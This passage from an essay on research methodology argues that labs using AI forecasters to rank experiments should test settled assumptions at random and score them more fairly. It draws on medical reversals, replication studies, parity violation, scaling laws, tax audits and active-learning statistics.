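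In general, the odds that a tested belief is false equal the odds that any given belief is false, multiplied by how many times more likely people are to test a false belief than a true one. That multiplier is 6 in this example. The table works backward from each of the three reversal rates, assuming those rates are accurate.

| Reversal rate among tested practices | Share of all practices that are false if the ratio is 1 | If it is 3 | If it is 6 | If it is 20 |
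|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 18% | 10% | 3% |
| 24% | 24% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 13% | 13% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Nobody has measured the ratio. Leading journals probably make the effective ratio higher, because they prefer trials with surprising results. CAST is evidence for a lower ratio, since many doctors were confident enough in the drugs to think it unethical to give patients a placebo. If doubt is a poor guide to which beliefs are false, the ratio is close to 1 and the medical figures need little correction.

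### Replication projects

Replication projects depend less on someone doubting a finding, because they typically repeat a sample of published studies. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large project, published in *Nature*, with similar success rates across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. In biomedicine, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of the experiments it repeated had replicated, depending on the criterion.

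A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed 274 effects from the SCORE project and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether an effect is real. After combining each pair of studies and correcting for bias in the original, López-Nicolás found evidence of a real effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method.

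Other projects check only whether the original data produce the published numbers. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that teams could fully reproduce 28% of articles from the raw data and 58% from the final dataset. These rates measure how well researchers documented their work, and a finding can be true even if its published numbers can't be reproduced.

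The replication rate of published findings, even if measured perfectly, would be a poor estimate of how often settled assumptions are true. A published finding is often new, surprising, and based on a single study, and few people rely on it yet. Its surprise is part of why it was published. A settled assumption has usually been in use for years, and if it were false, some of the work based on it might have visibly failed. This suggests that settled assumptions are false less often than published findings.

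Years of use, or even of supportive studies, can be misleading. By 2010, psychologists had published nearly 200 tests of the idea that using self-control drains a limited resource, and on average the tests showed a clear effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. A forecaster trained on the earlier studies would have given the effect a high probability. The experiment needed only a short computer task for each participant, so any of those laboratories could have run a large test years earlier.

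### A symmetry that nobody had tested

Physicists in the early 1950s took it for granted that a process and its mirror image are equally likely. This principle, called conservation of parity, had worked well in atomic and nuclear physics for nearly 30 years.

Then physicists found two particles, the tau and the theta, with the same mass and lifetime. They looked like one particle, but they decayed in two ways that parity conservation wouldn't allow for a single particle. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the evidence for parity conservation. They found plenty for the electromagnetic force and for the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but none for the weak force, which causes radioactive beta decay. Physicists had run many experiments on beta decay, but none had measured anything that would differ between the process and its mirror image.

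Chien-Shiung Wu and a group at the National Bureau of Standards ran one of the tests that Lee and Yang had proposed. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to make the nuclei spin in the same direction. If parity held, equal numbers of electrons would come out along the direction of spin and against it, but more came out against it.

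Richard Feynman later recalled telling Norman Ramsey, who was considering a test of parity, that he would bet 50 to 1 against finding a violation. Those odds imply a 2% chance of a violation, the same chance the forecaster gives of a "no" from the benchmark test. Wolfgang Pauli wrote in January 1957 that he was ready to bet a very high sum on a symmetrical result.

A forecaster trained on the physics of the time would presumably have agreed with Feynman and Pauli, since nearly all the papers in its training data would have assumed that parity was conserved. A 1928 paper by Richard Cox and two colleagues might have lowered its confidence. They reported an odd asymmetry in electrons from beta decay, which few people followed up but physicists later interpreted as an early sign of parity violation.

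Wu's experiment was difficult, and few laboratories could reach the low temperatures it required. But after hearing about the early results, Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich confirmed them in about four days with a Columbia University accelerator and mostly existing equipment. Anyone with an accelerator could have run their test cheaply, had they thought of it.

Many physicists then trusted a modified symmetry that combines mirror reflection with swapping matter for antimatter. In 1964, an experiment showed that this symmetry also fails, in about one in 500 decays of one kind of particle. After an assumption fails, closely related assumptions deserve a higher estimated chance of failure than the average settled belief.

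### The fastest way to multiply

The multiplication method taught in schools takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old student found one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

Mathematicians then widely believed that the best possible method for multiplying two n-digit numbers would take about n log n steps, according to *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026). For two numbers of a million digits, n log n is about 20 million, while n² is a trillion. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that an n log n method exists, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one in 2019, according to *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer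 science blog Computational Complexity.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that beats it. The algorithm takes about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ was at first 2⁻¹⁸². Other contributors soon raised κ to about 2⁻¹⁴ and completed a computer-checked proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes hundreds of results, including this one.

The value of testing a belief depends on whose decisions the result could change. Even with the larger κ, the formula gives a saving of only about 0.02% for trillion-bit numbers, so a programmer choosing a multiplication method would have gained nothing from the test. But Harvey considers the gap enormous because, for large enough numbers, it exceeds all the improvements made between 1971 and 2019.

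A forecaster trained on the literature of 2025 would have read that n log n was probably optimal. The only evidence was that many people had failed to do better and that the formula was neat; there was no proof. The same kind of evidence supported the belief that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) grows roughly as n². In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this. Aaronson had doubted it because there was no strong argument for it, and OpenAI has now proved that the exponent is 9/4.

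The test was cheap once a capable enough model existed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost around $1,000 to $11,000, excluding model development. The multiplication result may have needed more compute than average.

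Many projects can depend on one such belief. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch lists four assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. AI systems refuted three of them within about a month and proved the other. One of the refuted assumptions was about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers knew of 15 to 20 problems that had a substantially faster method if and only if this one did, so one algorithm changed the answer for all of them. Another refuted assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, supported many claims that other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that those claims may still be true, but researchers now need other evidence for them.

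Three out of four isn't a usable base rate, because refutations are likely to come before proofs. One fast algorithm is enough to refute a claim that a problem is hard, while proving the claim requires ruling out every possible algorithm. Harvey notes that most of the other results OpenAI released that day confirmed what mathematicians expected. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 solved problems (21%), but mathematicians may have expected some of those too.

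A neglected check can also take much less work than inventing an algorithm. In *A long division story*, Kaluđerović (2026) describes implementing a division method from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* and thinking the proof of a supporting theorem looked odd. Kaluđerović tried to prove the theorem again, could not, and found a case in which the method, accepted as correct for decades, goes wrong.

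### How large should a language model be?

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing between a larger language model and more training text. They recommended using most of any increase in computing to enlarge the model. Under their rule, a lab with 1,000 times the computing should make its model about 155 times larger but train it on only 6.5 times as much text.

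Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the rule in 2022, after training more than 400 models. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, by about 32 times each in this example. To check, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text). DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much computing as Gopher and did better on nearly every test.

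In 2021, a forecaster would probably have recommended the larger model, because labs had followed the rule and so produced little evidence against it. They had trained the biggest models of the time, including GPT-3 and Gopher, on roughly 300 billion tokens each, so the published results included no large model trained the way Chinchilla later was.

A few small training runs could have raised doubts about the 2020 result before anyone trained Gopher. In one of their experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of different sizes with equal amounts of computing, and the largest of those runs used about 0.5% as much as Gopher. Such runs would have needed care, though, because details of the set-up can distort the results. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 result partly on a learning-rate schedule that didn't match the length of each run. Later researchers traced more of the difference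 to how the 2020 study counted computing and tuned its smaller models.

The 2020 rule was only two years old when it proved false, and it was based on models much smaller than the ones labs used it to plan. New assumptions applied well beyond the evidence for them are likely to be wrong more often than ones supported by decades of varied evidence.

### Beliefs that survived

Parity, the n log n bound and the 2020 rule are well known partly because they proved false, so we can't use them to estimate how often settled beliefs prove false. The equivalence principle, which implies that all objects fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, has survived centuries of tests. Isaac Newton compared pendulums filled with different materials and found no difference to about one part in 1,000. The MICROSCOPE satellite compared titanium with platinum in orbit, and its final results, published in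 2022, showed no difference to about one part in 10¹⁵.

A forecaster would have predicted every one of those results correctly, and the satellite was expensive. The tests were still reasonable, because general relativity depends on the principle and some proposed theories predict tiny violations of it. A lab rarely has such a strong case for repeating a good test that its assumption has already passed.

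Tests of true beliefs can also raise false alarms. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy timed particles called neutrinos, and they seemed to travel faster than light. The team later traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Almost all physicists had rightly continued to accept relativity while they waited for an explanation.

### What rate should a lab assume?

A 1% to 10% chance of being false seems reasonable for a typical settled assumption, though this range is a judgement rather than a measurement. It covers most of the medical estimates if people are at least three times as likely to test a false belief as a true one. The break-even point for the number-format test is 2.8%, which falls inside the range, so the range alone doesn't determine whether the test is worth running. If the lab considers 1%, 5% and 10% equally likely, the average is about 5.3%, which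 is above the break-even point, so the lab should run the test.

A single rate would hide large differences between beliefs. Before CAST and before Wu's experiment, researchers had a great deal of data, but none of it could have exposed the mistake. By contrast, people would notice an inaccurate computer clock, because programs that rely on it fail when it drifts. The benchmark claim looks more like the belief in parity in 1956, since the lab has years of scores but no direct comparison with real work. Its chance of being false therefore belongs near the top of the range or above it. A lab could replace some of this guesswork with data by testing a few of its own assumptions, chosen at random.

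## What does it achieve to choose some tests at random?

A lab can find out how often its settled assumptions are false by spending a fixed part of its experimental budget on tests chosen at random. The forecaster doesn't influence the choice, so a claim it rates 99% likely to be true is as likely to be tested as one it rates 60% likely. The lab can therefore discover mistakes that its staff don't suspect and the forecaster rates as unlikely.

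The lab should make a separate list of its settled assumptions, with a test for each, and draw its random tests from that list. If it drew from all 100 proposals in a round, 95% of the draws would be ordinary improvements, and the benchmark test would come up once in 100 draws. This would usefully provide some results from tests the forecaster hadn't selected, but the lab would hardly ever test a settled assumption.

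### Forced exploration

The simplest precedent for choosing a share of tests at random is epsilon-greedy choice, a common method for bandit problems. It picks an option at random with a small probability, called epsilon, and otherwise picks the option that looks best. In an earlier example, a lab gave up on filter A after one unlucky failure, although A was better than filter B. If that lab picked a filter at random in 10% of projects, it would still use A about 50 times in the next 1,000 projects, even while it preferred B. By then, there would be about a 90% chance that A had the better record.

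With a constant epsilon, the lab keeps giving up the same share of its tests to random choices even after it has found the better filter. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, describe a method for finding the best of several options in as few trials as possible. It uses the results so far to estimate what fraction of trials each option should get. To stop a bad early estimate from ruling out an option for good, it also requires a minimum number of trials for every option, but this minimum shrinks as a share of the total because it grows roughly as the total's square root. Each option must have had about 10 trials after 100 in total, and about 100 after 10,000, so the minimum falls from 10% of the trials to 1%. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that when the searcher wants to be very sure of the answer, the method needs about as few trials as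 any method could, so the forced trials add little to the total in the long run.

These methods try every option many times. A lab with hundreds of settled assumptions can't test each one that often, but it can learn something about all of them by testing a random sample.

### What sixty tests can show

Suppose the lab draws 60 assumptions at random and they all pass. If 5% of the assumptions on its list were false, the chance of drawing 60 true ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The lab can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of the list is false.

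Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the share that is false is about 3/n. This limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The rule is common in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how companies use it, as regulators require, when a suspected side effect never appeared in their trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove a drug harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to the lab's tests. If they catch only 80% of false assumptions, 60 passes give an upper limit of about 6%.

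The sample also tests the forecaster. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave each of the 60 claims a 99% chance of being true, 0.6 of them would turn out false on average, and three or more would turn out false only about 2% of the time. Three false claims would therefore be good evidence of overconfidence. Fewer would be weaker evidence of good calibration, since a sample this small can easily miss moderate overconfidence.

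These figures are easy to interpret because the lottery is no more likely to pick false assumptions than true ones. The lab doesn't have to guess how to correct for biased selection, as it would with the medical reversal rates.

Knowing the rate of false assumptions can be worth more than the errors that the random tests find. Suppose the lab has 500 assumptions with the same stakes as the number format, each with a perfect test that takes 50 GPU-hours, and thinks it equally likely that 1% or 5% of them are false. Testing all 500 would save a net 2,000 GPU-hours on average. If the lab instead tests 60 at random, and tests the other 440 only if at least two of the 60 fail, it saves a net 6,500 or so on average, because it can usually judge from the sample whether the other tests are worth running.

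### Giving some assumptions a better chance

If every assumption is equally likely to be drawn, the selection doesn't reflect how much other work depends on each one. The lab would probably want to test its benchmark more often than an assumption about a minor tool. It can do this and still estimate how many assumptions are false, as long as it knows each assumption's probability of selection and none of those probabilities is zero. To get the estimate, it counts each failure as one divided by that assumption's probability of selection, then adds up the results.

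For example, the lab might give 50 assumptions with many dependants a 50% chance of a test this year, and the other 450 a 5% chance. It would run about 48 tests. If two assumptions from the first group and one from the second failed, it would estimate that 2/0.5 + 1/0.05 = 24 of the 500 were false, or 4.8%.

This works because a false assumption with a 5% chance of selection adds 20 to the estimate one time in 20, so on average it adds one. The average is also one for any other probability above zero. But an assumption with no chance of selection adds nothing whether it is true or false, and no weight can correct that. If the lab left 100 of its 500 assumptions out of the draw and estimated that 20 of the others were false, the total number of false assumptions could be anything from 20 to 120.

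*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) uses this method to choose which data to label. The algorithm sets a probability for each item, requests the label with that probability, and gives each labelled item a weight of one divided by its probability. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that these weights can correct the selection bias exactly because the algorithm sets the probabilities, so the bias is known. *UPAL* (2011) favours the items whose labels are most uncertain but gives every item some chance of being chosen.

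If the lab draws assumptions one at a time without repeats, it needs to adjust the weights, because the probabilities change as the list shrinks. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derive suitable weights in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. They also point out that any ranking can give every item some chance of being picked if one picks at random with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the top-ranked item.

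Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest that the lab should use the weights to measure errors but be careful about using them to retrain its forecaster. The weights improved estimates of a model's error and helped to train simple models, such as straight-line fits. With neural networks, they sometimes didn't help or made training worse, because the bias in the selected data can help prevent a network from fitting its training data too closely.

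Unequal draws also make the estimate noisier. In the example, one more failure in the second group would raise the estimate by 20. If the list contained four false assumptions in the first group and 20 in the second, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 20, nearly as large as the true total of 24. Giving every assumption the same chance would reduce the standard deviation to about 15 for the same number of tests. But the lab would then find an average of only 0.4 of the four important errors a year, compared with two under the unequal draw.

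### Random tax audits

The US tax service has long audited some returns at random and targeted others. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the service picks about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups of similar taxpayers and checks them almost line by line. It uses these audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, to find new kinds of misreporting, and to train a scoring system that helps choose returns for its ordinary audits. It leaves the results of ordinary audits out of the training so that the system doesn't learn only from cases it selected.

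Henderson and colleagues used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing 600 tax returns a year from more than 10,000. Every method chose returns at random for the first two years.

| How the returns were chosen | Extra tax found | Bias in the estimate of unpaid tax | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
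| 10% at random, estimate from a model trained on all audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% at random, estimate from the random audits alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Unequal draws with known probabilities | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing 10% of the returns at random reduced the tax found by about 5%, which could be due to chance, and cut the bias by more than half. An estimate from those random audits alone would in theory be unbiased, but it would be imprecise because there were only about 60 a year and the amounts people owe vary enormously. Pass-or-fail results vary less, so a lab learns more about its assumptions from 60 tests than the tax service learns about unpaid tax from 60 audits.

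The first method did well partly by luck, because its predictions were so uncertain that it picked a wide variety of returns anyway. Henderson and colleagues warn that this might not happen with a larger population and budget. It also won't happen for the benchmark test if a forecaster ranks that test 83rd every round.

Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers. In this comparison, 53% of random audits changed the tax owed by less than $200, compared with 36.5% of audits the service chose by predicted underpayment. Researchers at the lab will probably make a similar complaint, because nearly all the random tests will confirm what they already thought.

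### A rate appears before a particular mistake

If a lab runs 1,000 experiments a year and reserves 5% of them for random tests, it can run 50 such tests. With 500 settled assumptions on its list, it will test each one every ten years on average. If it draws from the full list every year, there is a 35% chance that it won't have tested the benchmark after ten years. Working through the list in random order would let it test every assumption within ten years, but the average wait would still be about five years.

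The lab will finish its first 60 tests in about 14 months. The random tests will therefore show how often the lab's assumptions are false long before they are likely to expose any particular false one. If 5% of the 500 assumptions are false, the first year's tests will find two or three of them and leave more than 20 in use. Giving the most important assumptions a higher chance of being drawn shortens the wait to test them. For example, if the benchmark has a 50% chance of being tested each year, the average wait is two years.

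### Do random experiments lead to better theories?

The argument so far supports choosing a small share of experiments at random alongside those chosen by ranking. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021), in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, make a much stronger case for random selection. In their simulations, scientists who chose every experiment at random developed better theories than scientists who let their theories guide their choices.

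The simulated scientists, or agents, studied an artificial world in which each observation had 20 or 100 measurable properties and fell into one of 2, 10 or 30 overlapping clusters. To run an experiment, an agent set one property and recorded some or all of the others. Its theory was a small neural network trained to compress each observation into three or six numbers and reconstruct it from them. Agents also shared observations or theories with one another.

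Dubova and colleagues ran 9,060 simulations with different worlds, group sizes and ways of sharing results. Some agents looked for observations close to ones their theory already explained well (confirmation), and some for observations close to ones it explained badly (falsification). Others tested points where two agents' theories differed, combined two of these strategies, or looked for observations as different as possible from earlier ones. The rest chose observations at random.

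When the final theories were scored on a representative sample of the whole world, random choice did best, novelty second best, and confirmation worst. The order almost reversed when each theory was scored only on data the agents had collected. Theory-guided agents had gathered narrower data, which were easier to explain, so their theories seemed successful but were often wrong. Giving the agents up to 100 random observations before they began didn't change the ranking.

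The journal *Collective Intelligence* published a version of the study in February 2026. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova says it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

One reason for that caution is that the final test rewarded theories that described all parts of the simulated world equally well, which favours agents with representative data. Real scientists often specialize, and Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring gave no credit for this. They also note that theory-guided experiments may be easier or faster to run. In addition, no result in the simulation could change a decision, so the agents had no equivalent of a test with many dependants.

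Jessica Hullman (2022) argues in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* that to draw experiments at random, a scientist needs some idea of which experiments are possible, and that idea is itself a kind of theory. A column in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, objects more broadly to research without hypotheses, which it calls "random walk science", because there are so many possible experiments.

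Choosing a share of the tests at random avoids most of this second difficulty, since the lab draws only from claims that its work already relies on. Hullman's objection still applies to the list of claims, because an assumption that nobody has written down can't be selected, and the most settled assumptions may be the hardest to notice. Physicists in 1950, for example, could easily have left parity conservation off such a list.

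A comment on Hullman's post describes a dispute among economists about whether people choose as game theory predicts. Those who thought so tended to run experiments on games where the theory works well, and those who disagreed picked games where it works badly, so each side kept finding support for its view. Researchers suggested testing the theory on randomly chosen games instead.

Other simulations gave mixed results. In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) replaced the artificial world with four established models of how people classify objects, choose between gambles, name colours and switch tasks. In each of 400 simulations, a program ran 50 rounds of ten experiments and fitted a simple statistical model to the results. The researchers compared random choice with four other strategies on each of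 the four psychological models. Random choice was better in eight of the 16 comparisons, worse in one and about equal in seven.

Choosing the experiments whose results the model was least sure of did no better than random selection in three cases and worse in the fourth. Falsification was the exception, beating random selection on choices between gambles but doing worse in the other three cases. The guided strategies mostly sampled a narrow range of conditions, as they had in the earlier study. Dubova was an author of both studies, so this one isn't fully independent.

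*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for a Google DeepMind system that tried to work out how two simulated agents learned from rewards. After each experiment, the system trained many neural networks of differing complexity, kept a varied set that explained the data reasonably well, and designed the next experiment to make their predictions disagree as much as possible. It recovered the correct structure of both agents in all eight attempts after 100 experiments, while random experiments needed 1,000.

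These results are compatible. ATLAS studied agents simple enough for its networks to represent, and compared several explanations at each step, whereas Musslick and colleagues fitted a model that could only approximate the truth. Éltető and colleagues say that random choice sometimes works better when the true process is complex or the available models are too limited. A forecaster can therefore save a lab a great deal of work if the explanations it considers include the true one, but can mislead the lab otherwise. Simulations by Dubova and colleagues suggest that the lab may not be able to tell from its own results whether it is being misled.

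### How large should the share be?

The evidence doesn't favour choosing everything at random. In real machine-learning experiments, three picks based on Claude Opus 5's forecasts came much closer to the best available improvement than three random picks did. The tax service would have found less than a third as much money if it had chosen only at random.

If a lab reserves a small share of its budget, say 5%, for randomly chosen tests, it should give up less than 5% of the expected improvement. To make room for these tests, the lab drops the lowest-ranked experiments it would otherwise have run, and if the ranking is any good, those have the least to offer.

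The number of random tests matters more than the percentage. The table shows what different percentages achieve for a lab that runs 1,000 experiments a year and has 500 settled assumptions.

| Random share | Tests a year | Time to run 60 tests | Average time between tests of one assumption | False assumptions found in the first year, if 5% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 years | 50 years | 0.5 |
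| 5% | 50 | 14 months | 10 years | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 7 months | 5 years | 5 |
| 20% | 200 | 4 months | 2.5 years | 10 |

A share of 5–10% looks reasonable for a lab of this size. It gives a usable error rate in about a year, and the tax comparison suggests that even 10% need not lose the lab much. A lab that runs only 100 experiments a year would need 12 years to complete 60 tests at a 5% share, so it would do better to pool results with other labs that rely on similar assumptions.

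Choosing 10% of tests at random may not be enough to keep a forecaster from going wrong. The theory-guided agents in the study by Dubova and colleagues did this, and their theories were still worse. But those agents mixed the random results with the rest. A lab that keeps its random tests separate can compare the forecaster's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar tests the forecaster selected. A large gap would reveal the kind of false success that the agents could not detect.

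Once the lab has run 60 tests and seen no more than one failure, it could cut the share to 1% or 2%, much as Garivier and Kaufmann let their minimum shrink. It shouldn't cut the share to zero, because new assumptions keep joining the list and old ones can stop being true. For example, a benchmark that tracks real work today may stop tracking it after the lab spends two more years choosing models by their scores on it.

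## How can the ranking give settled beliefs a fair score?

Random tests use only 5–10% of the lab's budget. The forecaster still ranks everything else, and most tests of settled assumptions will stay near the bottom unless the lab changes how it scores them. A score depends on the chance that the assumption is false, the loss if it is, and the price of the test. The lab can correct all three, although researchers have tested some corrections much better than others.

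### Capping confidence

The simplest correction is to limit how confident the forecaster can be. Dennis Lindley, the statistician who introduced expected information gain, argued that only matters of logic should be given a probability of 0 or 1. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

Cromwell's rule allows a forecaster to give the benchmark claim 98%, or even 99.9999%, so the lab would need a lower cap to change the ranking. In the number-format example, a perfect test takes 50 GPU-hours but is worth only 18 if the assumption has a 1% chance of being false. If the lab capped every claim's probability at 97%, the test would be worth 54 GPU-hours and the lab would run it.

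A cap is easy to apply, but it lowers confidence in true and false beliefs alike. If there were 500 such assumptions, the lab would now test all of them, using 25,000 GPU-hours. If only 1% were false, the tests would save 9,000 GPU-hours, for a net loss of 16,000. A cap would also give claims at 97.5% and 99.99% the same score, even though the forecaster may have been right to rate them differently. Caps on experiment forecasters seem to be only a proposal so far. The right cap would depend on how often near-certain claims are false, which the lab can measure.

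### Using the failure rate from random tests

If the lab tests 60 assumptions at random and three fail, it can score the rest using a figure near 5% instead of the forecaster's 1%. It shouldn't just copy the observed rate, though, because 60 passes would then imply that no assumption is ever false. A common solution is to treat the lab's estimate from before the tests as if it came from a few tests of its own. For example, if the lab expected 5% of its assumptions to be false, it could count that as 20 tests with one failure. If all 60 real tests then passed, the combined estimate would be one failure in 80, or about 1.3%.

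| Failures in 60 random tests | Estimated chance that an untested assumption is false | Value of a perfect test (GPU-hours) | Worth 50 GPU-hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 22.5 | No |
| 1 | 2.5% | 45 | No |
| 2 | 3.75% | 67.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 5% | 90 | Yes |

This correction requires nothing beyond the random tests. Machine-learning researchers routinely correct a model's probabilities against known outcomes, but applying this method to settled assumptions is still a proposal.

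A single rate works badly if it covers very different assumptions. The lab could keep one rate for assumptions whose failure would show up in everyday work and another for the rest, but each rate would then depend on fewer tests and more on the starting guess. The forecaster can still help rank the assumptions within each group. Even the model that was far too optimistic about solving open conjectures ranked them usefully.

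### Counting dependants

In the number-format example, suppose four other projects will build on the model from the training run, each using another 2,000 GPU-hours. If the format does harm, the lab will lose 10,000 GPU-hours instead of 2,000. Switching to the older format still adds only 200, because only the first run has to change.

At a 1% chance of harm, carrying on has an expected loss of 100 GPU-hours. A perfect test cuts this to 2, so the test is worth 98 GPU-hours instead of 18. At 5%, carrying on has an expected loss of 500, so without a test the lab would switch, using 200 GPU-hours. The test is then worth 190, because it lets the lab avoid switching in the 95% of cases where the format is harmless.

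The break-even chance for a test that takes 50 GPU-hours falls from 2.8% to about 0.5%, so the lab should run the test even if the forecaster's 1% is right. A single run of the noisy test was worth nothing at 1% but is now worth about 59 GPU-hours, because one alarm is enough to justify switching. If all five projects had to switch formats separately, the perfect test would be worth 90 GPU-hours at 1%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on how the projects are connected.

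To count the projects that depend on a belief, the lab needs a record of what each project relies on. Configuration files usually name the datasets, benchmarks and number formats, so a program could do much of the counting. It would miss beliefs that nobody writes there, such as the belief that a higher score means a more useful model.

The count can also be too high. Some projects that use a benchmark would reach the same conclusion without it, and a team that wants a test has a reason to list every project it can think of. It would be fairer to count only the work the lab would have to redo if the belief proved false. The case for counting dependants rests on decision theory and historical examples, such as the 15 to 20 problems tied to one assumption about adding three numbers. A lab could test the method by ranking old proposals with and without dependants and comparing the results.

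### Deciding which findings to repeat

Psychologists face a similar choice when they decide which published findings to repeat. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, define the expected utility of a claim as V × (1 − U), where V is the value of knowing whether the claim is true and U is the uncertainty about it. A replication gains V × (U before − U after). If it removed all the uncertainty, it would gain

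replication value = V × U before

They describe this as essentially the expected value of perfect information. In the original number-format example, V is the 1,800 GPU-hours that a timely switch saves. If U is the 1% chance of being wrong, the replication value is 18 GPU-hours, as before. But the formula leaves out the point at which the lab would switch without a test. With five projects and a 5% chance, it gives 490 GPU-hours instead of the correct 190.

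The formula also can't correct for a forecaster's overconfidence. If the forecaster's U is five times too low, the replication value will also be five times too low. Isager and colleagues note that even a valuable claim gets a low score if people are already quite certain of it.

They also describe a 2018 framework by Tom Hardwicke and colleagues, which estimates how much information a proposed replication would add to the existing evidence. Researchers could then combine this estimate with the value of the topic. In the notation above, this roughly means estimating U after the study instead of setting it to zero. A study that can't distinguish between the competing hypotheses then scores zero, however important the claim is.

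Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, propose a formula that needs only published figures:

replication value ≈ C / (Y + 1) × 1/√n

C is the number of times others have cited the paper, Y is its age in years and n is the number of participants. A nine-year-old paper with 500 citations and 25 participants scores 10. With 2,500 participants, it would score 1. Researchers would use the formula to shorten a long list and then examine the top candidates closely.

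The last term could help with settled assumptions because it measures how much evidence exists, regardless of what anyone believes. If 200 papers repeat a finding without testing it, n stays the same, but the citations raise the score.

The evidence for the formula is weak. The researchers who proposed it compared 167 psychology studies that others had chosen to replicate with 4,071 from a general collection. A randomly chosen replicated study scored higher than a randomly chosen study from the general collection about 80% of the time. This suggests that the formula's scores tend to match researchers' choices, but those choices may not have been good. Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij (2025), in *Thinking beyond RVCN*, point out that if researchers already picked the most useful targets, nobody would need a formula.

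They also tried it on two sets of studies they had already reviewed in detail. The scores barely correlated with a statistical measure of how strong the evidence was. In one set, the eight studies they had recommended for replication had a median score of 0.42, compared with 0.88 for the other 49. Citations are an even worse guide inside a lab, because nobody cites a paper each time they use a number format. A count of dependants is closer to what the lab needs.

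### Scoring a series and sharing the cost

In the number-format example, with a 1% chance of harm, one run of the noisy test is worth nothing but two runs are worth 9.5 GPU-hours. The lab should therefore ask the forecaster for the cheapest series of runs that could change the decision, and rank the series as a whole. The calculation follows from proven mathematical results, but the lab has to set aside money for the follow-up, or the first run is wasted.

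The runs also shouldn't share faults. If half of all false alarms came from a bug that would cause another in the second run, the value of the series would fall from 9.5 to 0.6 GPU-hours. The second run should therefore use different code or, better, a different method.

A lab can make a test cheaper by adding it to work that will happen anyway. For example, the lab's engineers probably use its models already. To test the benchmark, the lab could randomly assign them older and newer versions for ordinary jobs and record how useful each one was. This would cost much less than a separate study.

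An added check has to run under the conditions of the main work. If the engineers use only the lab's best models, for instance, the scores may be too close together to show whether the benchmark works. The evidence for this approach is mostly anecdotal. For example, the robot scientist Adam cast doubt on an assumption about yeast by using growth measurements recorded for another purpose.

### How cheaply can AI agents repeat experiments?

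Repeating experiments by hand can be slow and expensive. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a cancer biology project in which replicating a paper cost $52,574 and took 197 weeks on average. AI agents can't do most of that laboratory work, but they have made it much cheaper to check computational results.

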